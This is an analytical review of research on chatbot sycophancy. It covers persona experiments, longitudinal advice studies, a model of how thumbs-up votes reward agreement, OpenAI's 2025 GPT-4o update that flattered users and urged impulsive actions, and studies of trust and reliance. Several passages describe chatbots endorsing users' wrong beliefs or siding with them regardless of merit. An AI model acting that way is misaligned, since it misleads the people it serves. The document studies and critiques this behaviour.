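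| Average improvement in emails (0–5 scale) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The first three rows come from benchmarks, the next two from the policy discussions and the last from the emails. The persona that best resisted pressure got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, and all six differences in those two rows are statistically significant. People who used the objective persona also reported less trust than those who used the default (3.73 vs. 4.26).

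Naveed and Fain's "accuracy–approval gap" doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The policy questions had no right answers, so the participants who rated the objective persona never saw it defend a correct answer or another persona abandon one. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell whether users would prefer a less accurate chatbot, because they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks.

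They also acknowledge that they didn't separate agreement from tone. The objective persona was told to "push back directly", skip unnecessary praise and keep things short, while both sycophantic personas were told to be warm. Participants may therefore have disliked either the disagreement or the manner. The respect item, "The LLM treated my viewpoint respectfully", doesn't separate the two, since someone whose viewpoint has just been criticized could mark it down even if the criticism was polite. A fifth persona that was warm but didn't give in would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

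In the writing study, final email quality didn't differ detectably between personas. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, emails written with the objective persona scored 0.03 points higher than those written with the default, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.18. The average email improved by only 0.30 points, so the interval includes differences about half that large in either direction. The task may also have been too easy to reveal a difference, as 64% of the writers described their English as advanced. The published ratings come only from the policy discussions, so we don't know whether the writers who liked their chatbot most were the ones whose emails improved.

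### Why extra sycophancy earned no extra approval

Neither sycophantic persona got significantly higher ratings than the default, possibly because of a ceiling effect. Participants who give the default a 5 out of 5 can't report liking another persona more. Average satisfaction with the default was 4.41, so the hard-sycophantic persona could have beaten it by at most 0.59 points, which is less than the gap between the default and the objective persona.

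Naveed and Fain suggest instead that the default is already sycophantic, so users may not have experienced much difference. The benchmarks partly support this. When a user said he really liked a piece of work, the default gave more positive feedback about as often as the sycophantic personas did. The default and the personas differed much more in how often they gave up correct answers, but that situation hardly comes up in a conversation about plastics.

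People may also like moderate friendliness best. Kirk and colleagues found that liking peaked at a moderately relationship-seeking version and fell for the most intense one, even though their 100-point scale left plenty of room for higher ratings. They estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that peak. If sycophancy works similarly, a company could make its chatbot more agreeable without making users like it more.

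With about 50 people per persona, the study may also have missed a small benefit. The confidence intervals for satisfaction extend nearly 0.3 points either side of each estimate. A larger study could test for a ceiling effect by reporting how many participants gave the top rating, and by asking people to compare the default and sycophantic personas side by side, which can reveal a preference even if both would get a 5.

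### Three weeks of personal advice

The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues measured how ratings changed as people kept using a sycophantic chatbot. All of the 1,364 participants except those in the group without AI had up to twelve conversations about something unwise they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. These are the topics where validation is most likely to differ from a balanced reply.

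Users of the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than users of the neutral or challenging ones. Feeling understood was the only session rating that rose over the three weeks, and it rose faster with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. But in Kirk and colleagues' four-week study, feelings of being understood and connected declined for every version, and fastest for the relationship-seeking ones. The two studies differed in model, country, topics and wording, so it isn't clear which result would hold for an ordinary chatbot.

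Each week, participants also rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They were still more inclined to ask friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale for the sycophantic chatbot than for the neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate variable. They attribute 59% of the 0.37-point difference to feeling understood, 48% to perceived helpfulness and 34% to positive mood.

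These shares add up to 141%, so they can't be separate parts of one effect. Each share is the chatbot's effect on a rating, such as feeling understood, multiplied by the strength of the link between that rating and the final outcome, then divided by the total effect. For feeling understood, that is 0.22 / 0.37, or 59%. But people who feel understood also tend to find a conversation helpful and leave it in a better mood, so analyzing each rating separately counts whatever the three have in common three times. Similarly, asking about feeling understood twice, in slightly different words, could produce two shares of about 59% without feeling understood explaining 118% of the effect. A single analysis containing all three ratings would avoid this double counting, and its shares could add up to more than 100% only if sycophancy also had some other effect that made people less inclined to turn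 to the chatbot.

Even a well-specified joint analysis wouldn't prove that feeling understood causes people to prefer the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbots but couldn't randomly assign how understood people felt. Among users of the same chatbot, those who enjoy talking to machines may both feel more understood and be more willing to ask a machine for advice, without either causing the other. Someone who has come to depend on the chatbot may also decide afterwards that it understands her. And if a good overall impression of the chatbot raises people's ratings of its specific qualities (a halo effect), almost any favorable rating would appear to mediate the preference.

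To test the path directly, an experimenter would have to vary how understood people feel while keeping agreement constant. For example, two neutral chatbots could give the same balanced advice about a quarrel, but only one would first restate the user's account accurately and in detail. If people felt more understood by that chatbot and were more inclined to return to it for advice, the causal explanation would be much more convincing.

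## What a thumbs-up can and cannot show

In experiments on liking and satisfaction, researchers ask every participant the same questions. Chatbot companies also collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes, which are optional. These votes come from real users asking the chatbot their own questions, in numbers few experiments can match. But each vote records only approval or disapproval, and users often vote before they could know whether the response was right.

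### How a vote comes about

Ines has just read that she can deduct the full $2,000. She first has to decide whether to rate the answer or just close the window. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, notes that people are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as helpful or problematic, so its feedback data probably contains too many of both.

A thumbs-up is much better evidence that an answer is correct when the user can check the answer before voting. A programmer who asks for a piece of code can run it first. If Ines votes on the answer to her tax question, she does so within a minute or two of reading it, when she has seen that it was clear, friendly and in line with what she expected. She hasn't checked the tax rule, because she wanted the chatbot to do that for her, and the tax office may not query her return for a year.

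Ines then has to fit her impressions of the reply into one vote. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) points out that a binary vote reveals little about which aspects of a response influenced the rater. Ines may have pressed thumbs-up because the chatbot agreed with her, because it complimented her or because she thought it was correct. These reasons also overlap. She believes the answer is $2,000, so a reply with that figure looks correct to her. Even a user who tries to vote only on accuracy will tend to reward agreement.

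### A simple model of approval

Suppose that users are right 80% of the time, that everyone votes, and that nobody can tell whether the chatbot's answer is correct. Their votes depend only on whether it agrees with them. Agreement gets a thumbs-up 90% of the time and disagreement 50%. Of 100 users, 80 are right and 20 are wrong, which gives these results for two invented chatbots:

| | Thumbs-up from the 80 who are right | Thumbs-up from the 20 who are wrong | Total approval | Accuracy |
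|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 72 | 10 | 82% | 100% |
| Always agreeing | 72 | 18 | 90% | 80% |

The less accurate chatbot scores 8 points higher. Ten of the 18 thumbs-down votes for the accurate one come from users whose mistakes it corrected.

Suppose that some users discover a wrong endorsement before they vote, and that all of them vote it down. If *d* is the share who discover it, the always-agreeing chatbot gets a thumbs-up from 90% × (1 − *d*) of the users who are wrong, while the always-correct one still gets 50%. The always-correct chatbot gets more thumbs-ups from these users only if *d* is greater than 1 − 50/90, or about 44%. Users who discover the mistake after voting, or who discover it but don't vote, don't count toward the 44%.

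How often users are right doesn't affect the threshold. If they were right 95% of the time, the accurate chatbot would trail by only 2 points, but 44% of misled users would still have to find out they were wrong before it took the lead. The threshold falls when users take correction better. If a more tactful chatbot got a thumbs-up for 70% of its corrections, it would take the lead once 22% of the sycophantic chatbot's wrong endorsements came to light.

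Approval can look like a good measure of accuracy even when no user checks anything. The neutral chatbot from the earlier example answered 86 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. It was right in 72 of the 78 cases where it agreed with users and in 14 of the 22 where it disagreed. If users vote as before, its correct answers get 83% approval and its wrong answers 67%. This difference exists only because its correct answers agreed with users more often than its wrong answers did, but an analyst could easily conclude that users recognize correct answers.

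If the company trained this chatbot to earn more thumbs-up votes, the chatbot could do so most quickly by agreeing in the other 22 cases as well. That would raise approval from 81% to 90% but lower accuracy from 86% to 80%. A signal can therefore be informative about an existing chatbot and still be a bad target for training.

When some users don't vote, the approval gap between the two chatbots can widen or narrow even though users' opinions of them stay the same. If 15% of displeased users vote but only 5% of pleased ones do, approval is 60% for the always-correct chatbot and 75% for the always-agreeing one, a gap of 15 points instead of the 8 found when everyone votes. If the two voting rates are swapped, approval is 93% and 96%, and the gap shrinks to 3 points.

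### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

OpenAI refines its models by having them write responses, scoring these with several reward signals, and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, among other things.

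OpenAI also used votes to decide whether to release the update. In a small A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, it compared thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's other evaluations generally looked good too, but none of those required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

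The A/B test was badly suited to catching this problem because it partly relied on the same kind of data as the training. If users upvote agreement, training on their votes produces a more agreeable model, which then scores better in the next round of votes. Side-by-side preferences and usage patterns don't help much, since people can prefer a response or keep using a chatbot without knowing whether it is right. The testers were useful because they compared the model's behavior with OpenAI's written principles, and didn't just report whether they liked the answers to their own questions.

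OpenAI's account of this incident falls short of proof that thumbs-up data makes chatbots sycophantic. Its "early assessment" is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part". It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI doesn't report a comparison with the same update trained without the new thumbs-up signal, which would show how much the votes contributed. Later descriptions can sound more certain. Frik and colleagues, for instance, write that OpenAI identified the signal as one of the contributing factors.

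OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from earlier the same week, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. In the model above, this would help because more users would discover a wrong endorsement before rating it, but it wouldn't help with mistakes that users never discover.

### What Claude users voted for

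Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 563,612 interactions that Claude users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the votes were thumbs-up. The researchers used a language model to flag conversations with "disempowerment potential", which they divide into three kinds:

- Reality distortion potential means that the chatbot could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory.
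- Value judgment distortion potential means that the user lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong.
- Action distortion potential means that the user hands over personal decisions, for example by having the chatbot write every message to a partner.

This category is broader than sycophancy, although the same researchers found in a separate sample that sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism of reality distortion. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up votes than the baseline.

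Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Users' ratings were still above the baseline when they had apparently adopted false beliefs, but substantially below it when the chatbot had distorted their value judgments or actions. In its summary of the study, Anthropic calls this a reversal and says that users tend to rate such conversations poorly when they appear to have acted on the output.

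That goes further than the evidence, because the low ratings are partly built into the definitions. The language model was to count an action as distorted only if the user had acted because of the chatbot and had also expressed regret or resentment, or acknowledged that the action didn't reflect their own judgment. The rule for value judgments similarly required regret, discomfort or disavowal. A user who sent the chatbot's message to her ex-partner and was delighted with the reply wouldn't count. The finding therefore shows little more than that users who complain that a chatbot led them astray give it bad ratings.

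Suppose 100 users each send a message the chatbot wrote. Ninety are content, and 90% of them vote thumbs-up, while the other ten say they regret sending it, and 30% of them do. Approval among everyone who acted is 84%, which is above the baseline in the Claude data, but a researcher who counts only the ten who regret it would report 30%.

The rule for false beliefs didn't require regret. A user could qualify by thanking the chatbot for opening her eyes, and people who say this are likely to be pleased with the conversation. So the high ratings in this category may also result partly from the rule. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the regret markers explain the low ratings, and they take the high ones to suggest that people can adopt false beliefs without noticing. This is plausible and fits what the simple model predicts for mistakes that nobody discovers. But we can't learn from either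 result what share of misled users eventually find out, and that share determines whether wrong endorsements lose votes.

The finding that potentially disempowering conversations get above-average ratings avoids this circularity but has other problems. The researchers couldn't observe how the same users would have rated a more balanced reply. They also classified whole conversations, so they can't trace a vote to a particular piece of validation. Differences in topic are less likely to explain the higher ratings, because the researchers report the same pattern in every domain.

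Timing may explain part of the gap. The share of thumbs-up votes rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and potentially disempowering conversations became more common over roughly the same period. These conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall. Sharma and colleagues appear to have compared them with an average for the whole period. If so, the conversations would score above that average even if they were no more popular than others from the same month. This could account for at most about 4 percentage points, the difference between the best month and the overall average. Comparing conversations within each month would show how much timing contributed.

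In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues examined a preference model, which companies use during training to predict which responses people would favor. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one up to 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best answer. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses, yet it neither strongly favored disempowering answers, as the users who voted appeared to, nor strongly penalized them.

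### Does preference data reward unwarranted agreement?

The idea that human feedback causes sycophancy predates both cases. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants and traced it partly to human preference data, in which people choose between responses. Researchers often cite the paper for the view that models flatter users because people reward flattery.

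Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this view on three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, users voted between replies that usually came from different models. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four replies. The researchers had a language model score how agreeable each reply was and judge whether any agreement was inappropriate, meaning that the user's claim needed correction or qualification.

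| Share of comparisons in which | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preferred reply was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| The preferred reply was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Only the preferred reply agreed inappropriately | 8.8% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| Only the other reply agreed inappropriately | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.5% |

People preferred the more agreeable reply somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, but in general they rewarded inappropriate agreement only a little. The last two rows differ by 2.4 points at most.

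These differences look small partly because in most comparisons either both replies agreed inappropriately or neither did. When only one did, people preferred it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Grading errors would tend to pull these figures toward 50%, so the real preferences may be a little stronger. If people reliably noticed and disliked unwarranted agreement, they would have chosen it much less than half the time.

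The averages also conceal large differences between topics. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable reply won by 23.4 percentage points, but in Community Alignment it lost by 2.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the choice of annotators matter. For instance, someone voting on a reply to her own message may vote to defend herself, while a crowdworker pretending to have written the message has less reason to.

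The 2023 paper can still be right that human feedback contributes to sycophancy. In these datasets, agreeable replies often won when the user's claim was valid. For valid factual claims, their margin was 14 to 15 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. People may have chosen those replies for good reasons, but a model trained on their choices could learn to agree with users even when they are wrong, as in the invented example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a model on the data to test it.

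Sycophancy can also come from sources other than preference data. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an AI judge instead of people. They selected 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and wrote one set of grading instructions that emphasized each value and another that suppressed it. Models trained under the emphasizing instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. The difference is modest, and the values were chosen to produce it, but it shows that a model can become more sycophantic without people rewarding flattery.

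We also can't infer much about thumbs-up votes from these results. A person who sees one reply endorsing $2,000 and another saying $1,200 knows there is something to check, but Ines saw only one reply. Side-by-side comparisons may therefore reward unwarranted agreement less than thumbs votes do. An experimenter could test this by showing some people both replies and asking which they prefer, and showing others just one and asking for a thumbs vote.

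### Feedback forms that separate the reasons for a vote

A company or researcher who wants to know why users approve of a response can ask a few more questions. Ines could answer these after she votes:

| Question | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| "Did you already have an answer in mind, and did the reply agree with it?" | Agreement |
| "Did you like the way the reply spoke to you?" | Tone and praise |
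| "Do you think the answer is correct?" | Perceived correctness |
| "How do you know?" (I checked it / I already knew / It sounded right) | Whether she could have noticed a mistake |

The last question is probably the most useful, because it lets an analyst compare votes from people who checked the answer with votes from those who didn't. Responses to it still need caution, because Ines would sincerely say that she already knew.

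Some evidence suggests that more specific feedback is worth collecting. According to Frik and colleagues, a 2023 experiment found that models learned more from feedback on particular components of a system than from feedback on its overall output, and most from several types of feedback combined. But they warn that detailed forms may not reveal what influenced a rater. A halo effect, for instance, could raise all the ratings Ines gives. Longer forms also put people off, so it makes sense to show them to a small random sample of users, including some who would never have voted on their own.

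Delayed ratings address a different problem: users vote before they can know whether the advice was right. A company could ask Ines about the chatbot's advice after the tax office has processed her return. In the simple model, if 20% of users discover a wrong endorsement on the day, the always-agreeing chatbot gets 86% approval and rates higher than the always-correct one. If 60% have discovered it by the time they vote, it gets 79% and rates lower. The company should keep the immediate vote too, since the change between the two is informative. It should also try hard to reach people who have stopped using the chatbot, because those who had the worst experience may be the least likely to answer. For many questions, though, no later event will reveal the mistake; the tax office may accept Ines's return even if the advice was wrong.

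Finding mistakes that users never notice requires checking the answers independently. An auditor could take a random sample of conversations about questions with known answers, have experts mark each reply without seeing the vote, and calculate approval separately for correct endorsements, wrong endorsements, correct disagreements and wrong disagreements. If correct endorsements got 90% approval and wrong ones 72%, this would suggest that about one in five misled users had noticed before voting. If correct disagreements got only 50%, the votes would favor wrong endorsements over corrections. Including unrated conversations would show whether chatbots are wrong more often when people vote than when they don't.

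Personal advice is harder to audit because there may be no known answer. An auditor can still test whether the chatbot's agreement depends on who is asking. If Ines describes a quarrel with a friend and the chatbot says she is in the right, the auditor can describe the same quarrel from the friend's point of view. If the chatbot then says the friend is in the right and Ines is to blame, at least one of its endorsements was unwarranted, even if both people would give it a thumbs-up.

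## Measuring trust

Trust concerns answers a user hasn't seen yet, while a thumbs-up rates an answer they have already read. Trust may therefore better predict whether the user will follow the chatbot's advice next time. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and occasionally by asking people how often they expect the chatbot to be right.

### Trust questionnaires

In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) cite a review that counted 30 scales for trust in technology and many single-question measures. The table shows two established scales, a short version of one of them, and a numerical estimate for comparison.

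| Measure | Sample items | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, performance part (4 items) | Dependable, capable, consistent | 0–7 |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, moral part (6 items) | Truthful, genuine, considerate | 0–7 |
| Trust in Automation Scale (12 items) | "I am confident in the system"; "The system is deceptive" (reverse-scored) | 1–7 |
| Short Trust in Automation Scale (3 items) | "I am confident in the AI assistant"; "The AI assistant is reliable"; "I can trust the AI assistant" | 1–7 |
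| Perceived reliability | "Of 100 questions like this, how many would it answer correctly?" | 0–100 |

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, by Malle and Ullman, separates the belief that a system is capable (performance trust) from the belief that it has integrity (moral trust). Sun and Wang similarly distinguish cognitive from affective trust. The distinction is useful in research on sycophancy because a user could think that a chatbot knows tax law but flatters her, or that it means well but gets things wrong. The two kinds of trust don't always change by the same amount. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, labeling a reply as human rather than AI raised moral trust by 1.09 points but performance trust by only 0.56.

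Some of the items overlap with sycophancy. A chatbot instructed to take the user's side will probably seem considerate, and one that agrees with everything is, in a sense, consistent. Reporting each item separately would show whether ratings of "truthful" and "capable" also rose.

McGrath and colleagues tested whether the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues developed for machines in general, also works for AI. In two studies with 270 people each, participants read a short description of an AI product, such as an assistant that recommends phone plans. Average trust was 5.03 when the assistant had previously found them a good plan and 3.38 when it had left them with poor reception for six months. The gap was larger (5.09 against 2.83) between an honest assistant and one that had quietly put paying sponsors first. People who generally trust machines tended to give higher scores,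 while a general tendency to trust other people made little difference.

The short version keeps three items that did especially well statistically. Although none of them mentions honesty, the scale still detected dishonesty. With new participants, trust scores were 2.6 points higher for the competent assistant than for the incompetent one, and 2.4 points higher for the honest assistant than for the one that favored sponsors. But the total score doesn't show which problem people noticed, so a sycophantic chatbot could get a low score because users think it is incompetent or because they think it is insincere.

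These tests also used obvious differences between products. Experiments on sycophancy typically find differences in trust of less than one point, and the validation studies provide little evidence on whether the scales measure such small differences well after a live conversation.

### Asking how often the chatbot is right

None of these questionnaires can show that trust is too high. Suppose Ines rates her trust at 5.5 out of 7 and the chatbot answers 60% of tax questions correctly. Nobody can say whether 5.5 is too high, because no level of accuracy corresponds to it. Converting 5.5 out of 7 to 79% doesn't help, since she didn't mean that 79% of the answers would be right.

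Participants estimate a chatbot's accuracy in the same units as its actual score, so a researcher can subtract the score from the estimate. In the earlier example, users expected 75 correct answers from a chatbot that gave 60, so they overestimated it by 15. Perceived reliability is the only measure in the table that allows this comparison. Experimenters can also pay participants for accurate estimates, which is impossible for a rating that has no right answer.

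A question that asks for a percentage also has to refer to problems that the researcher has given the chatbot. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide to these instruments, describes a scale that asks what percentage of the time a robot will meet certain criteria. Some of the criteria concern the robot's attitudes, which nobody can count. "Questions like this" could mean questions about laptops, questions about tax or anything Ines might ask, so it makes sense to show participants a few examples first.

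With a sycophantic chatbot, one overall estimate can also hide the most important belief, which is how often the user expects the chatbot to be right when it agrees with her. Ines might put this at 90%, but her overall estimate at 75%. Asking about agreement and disagreement separately would reveal the difference. Neither estimate would show whether she thinks the chatbot is honest, so a questionnaire is still worth including.

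### Three experiments in which sycophancy raised trust

The best-known evidence that sycophancy increases trust comes from the published version of Cheng and colleagues' work, which reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from Reddit. Commenters had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants didn't know the commenters' verdict. They read a reply that either affirmed the poster's actions or agreed with the commenters.

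The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply. The third is the live-chat experiment described earlier, in which a chatbot either justified or condemned people's actions in a real conflict. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in scale points. Cheng and colleagues measured trust from 0 to 7 with the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, and everything else from 1 to 7.

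| | Imagined dispute, style varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Live conversation (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Perceived response quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
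| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All 18 effects are statistically significant after correction for testing several outcomes. In the three experiments, sycophancy increased people's sense of being in the right by 62%, 43% and 25%, and reduced their willingness to repair the conflict by 28%, 21% and 10%. Willingness to repair is the average rating of three statements about apologizing, doing something to make things better and changing one's own behavior. Participants who imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person. They apologized or admitted fault in 75% of the messages after the critical reply and 50% after the sycophantic one. Writing a message is closer to behavior than giving a rating, although nobody received the messages.

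Sycophancy raised performance trust by about the same amount in the first experiment as in the live conversations, but its effect on how strongly participants felt they were in the right was twice as large in the first. People may be easier to sway about a stranger's quarrel than about their own. Measuring only trust would have made the chatbots look about equally influential in both.

The results for the source labels separate trust from influence even more clearly. People who thought a human had written the reply trusted it more, rated its quality higher and were more willing to return for advice. But the label had no significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it didn't significantly change the effect of sycophancy on either. A small effect might have gone undetected. Still, the label raised performance trust more than sycophancy did in the live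 conversations, so if sycophancy influenced people mainly through trust, the label should probably have had a visible effect on these two outcomes as well.

In the first experiment, sycophancy raised moral trust less when the reply was warm than when it was neutral (interaction −0.57, p adjusted for multiple tests below .05). The 0.61 in the table seems to be the effect for the neutral style. If so, the effect for the warm style was only about 0.04 points. When a reply takes the user's side, warmth may make it look more like flattery, which would fit what Sun and Wang found about authenticity.

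### Why disputes without correct answers can't show overtrust

The live experiment can't show that people placed more performance trust in the sycophantic chatbot than it deserved, because without an independent verdict on the conflicts, nobody knows how often either chatbot was right.

Suppose that 60% of the participants had behaved reasonably. A sycophantic chatbot that justifies everyone would be right about 60% of them, and a critical one that condemns everyone would be right about 40%, so participants would be correct to consider the sycophantic chatbot more capable. If only 40% had behaved reasonably, the critical chatbot would deserve more trust. Participants also had some reason to trust a chatbot that agreed with them. Someone who is reasonably confident that she treated her sister fairly will think a chatbot that says so has understood the situation.

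The imagined disputes come closer to having correct answers, since a majority of Reddit commenters had reached a verdict on each. Participants gave higher ratings to the reply that contradicted it. But a majority verdict on Reddit is a weak standard for who is morally at fault. Cheng and colleagues also selected the four disputes partly because GPT-4o disagreed with the commenters, so a chatbot's replies to them are little evidence of its general ability. Even if everyone accepted the verdicts, a rise of 0.47 points on a trust scale would not correspond to any number of correct answers.

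The case for miscalibrated moral trust is somewhat better. In the live conversations, the instructions fixed each chatbot's verdict before the participant typed anything. Neither chatbot was giving an honest assessment, so honesty can't justify the sycophantic chatbot's higher score. The sycophantic chatbot may have been more considerate, however, which counts toward the same score. According to Cheng and colleagues' preprint, participants described it as objective, fair or unbiased about as often as the critical one, which suggests that many of them didn't realize it would have sided with anyone.

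### An experiment in which sycophancy lowered trust

In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) found that people trusted a sycophantic chatbot less than standard ChatGPT. Fifty participants used standard ChatGPT, and another 50 used a custom version instructed to agree with them. They answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died, giving an initial answer and then a final one. Between the two answers, they had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could choose whether to do so on the other two. Half of each group learned the correct answer after each question.

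With ChatGPT, 47 of the 50 participants used the chatbot and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 29 with the sycophantic version. Participants also filled in an eight-item trust questionnaire before and after the task. Reported trust rose among ChatGPT users and fell among users of the sycophantic version. In the sycophantic group, no item changed by more than one point on a five-point scale.

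Carro's results may differ from Cheng and colleagues' partly because some of Carro's participants found out that the chatbot was wrong. Cheng and colleagues' participants, who discussed quarrels with a chatbot, never received a correct verdict. Among users of Carro's sycophantic version, reported trust fell significantly in those who learned the correct answers (p = .0016) but did not change significantly in the others (p = .26). With about 25 people in each subgroup, this contrast suggests but doesn't prove that revealing the answers lowered trust.

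The behavioral results suggest that seeing the answers is only part of the explanation. Of the 25 people who used the sycophantic version and never saw the answers, 16 followed it throughout. At least 22 of the 25 people in the corresponding ChatGPT subgroup must have done so, because only three ChatGPT users in total did not.

People can also notice a problem without seeing the correct answer. If someone guesses that Napoleon died in March and the chatbot immediately congratulates her, she may suspect that it would have accepted any month. But someone describing a quarrel usually believes her own account, so she is more likely to take the chatbot's agreement as a sign of good judgment. Carro acknowledges that the chatbot's agreement was highly exaggerated, which would have made it easier to spot.

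The two findings may also be compatible. Carro compared the sycophantic chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT, while Cheng and colleagues compared theirs with a chatbot that condemned the user. If people trust an ordinary chatbot most, a sycophantic one less and a condemning one least, we should expect both results. An experiment with all three chatbots, on factual questions and personal disputes, could test this.

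Carro's measure of behavior is hard to interpret because a participant has to change her answer to follow ChatGPT when it contradicts her, but only has to keep her answer to follow the sycophantic chatbot when it agrees with her. Choosing to consult the chatbot again is better evidence of reliance, but Carro combined that choice with following the chatbot's answers in one score.

By the behavioral measure, the 16 people who followed the sycophantic version throughout without seeing the answers trusted the chatbot. But 15 of them said that its responses were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 gave its tendency to agree with them as the reason.

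Carro also rejected 70 participants beyond the 100 in the results, some because they didn't follow instructions and others because the custom chatbot gave accurate answers when it should have agreed with them. Only the sycophantic group could lose people for the second reason, so the two groups may have differed in more than which chatbot they used.

### How well reported trust predicts reliance

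Trust questionnaires strongly predict what people say they will do. In McGrath and colleagues' studies, trust scores and a few other variables explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intention to follow an AI's recommendations. But participants answered both sets of questions in the same sitting, about the same short description, and never had to act on their answers. The researchers also chose the items for the short scale partly because they correlated with intentions, although the scale also predicted the intentions of new participants.

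Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, compared people's reported trust in an AI with their decisions. Sixty people answered science questions, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an initial answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and then made a final choice. After learning the correct answer, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them with the task. When the AI next disagreed with them, they were more likely to switch to its answer if they had just reported high trust. The correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across the three versions of the experiment.

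These figures are much higher than the correlation for individual decisions would be. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled the decisions of all participants, grouped them by trust rating and correlated each rating with the share of decisions in which people switched. Averaging removes most of the unpredictability of individual choices. Suppose that all ratings from 0 to 10 are equally common, and that the share of decisions in which people switch rises by 6 percentage points with each step, from 20% at a rating of 0 to 80% at 10. The correlation between ratings and average switching is then 1.0. But the correlation between a single rating and the decision that follows is 0.38, so trust accounts for about 14% of the variation in whether people switch.

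Pooling also mixes the question of whether people who trust the AI more rely on it more with the question of whether the same person relies on it more when her trust is higher. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on the first question and concluded that the correlation across people was on average "quite low". Trust and reliance could still be clearly related within each person. Ines might follow the chatbot more often whenever her trust rises, while her accountant trusts it more than she does but hardly ever needs its advice. Researchers who collect repeated ratings should therefore report both relationships.

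The correlation across people is low partly because other factors also influence reliance. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists accuracy, task difficulty and previous experience with the system alongside trust. Difficulty can move trust and reliance in opposite directions. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes how people may depend more on an automated aid when a task gets harder for them, although the aid also makes more mistakes, which may reduce their trust. For example, a person might rely on a chatbot more for an obscure tax rule than for a simple one, even though she trusts its answer less.

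Pal and colleagues interviewed students who doubted AI but used it heavily, and concluded that trust and reliance may operate independently. But heavy use despite low trust doesn't show that the two are uncorrelated. If eight students rated their trust from 1 to 4 out of 10, and those at 4 used AI twice as often as those at 1, trust would predict use even though all eight were skeptical.

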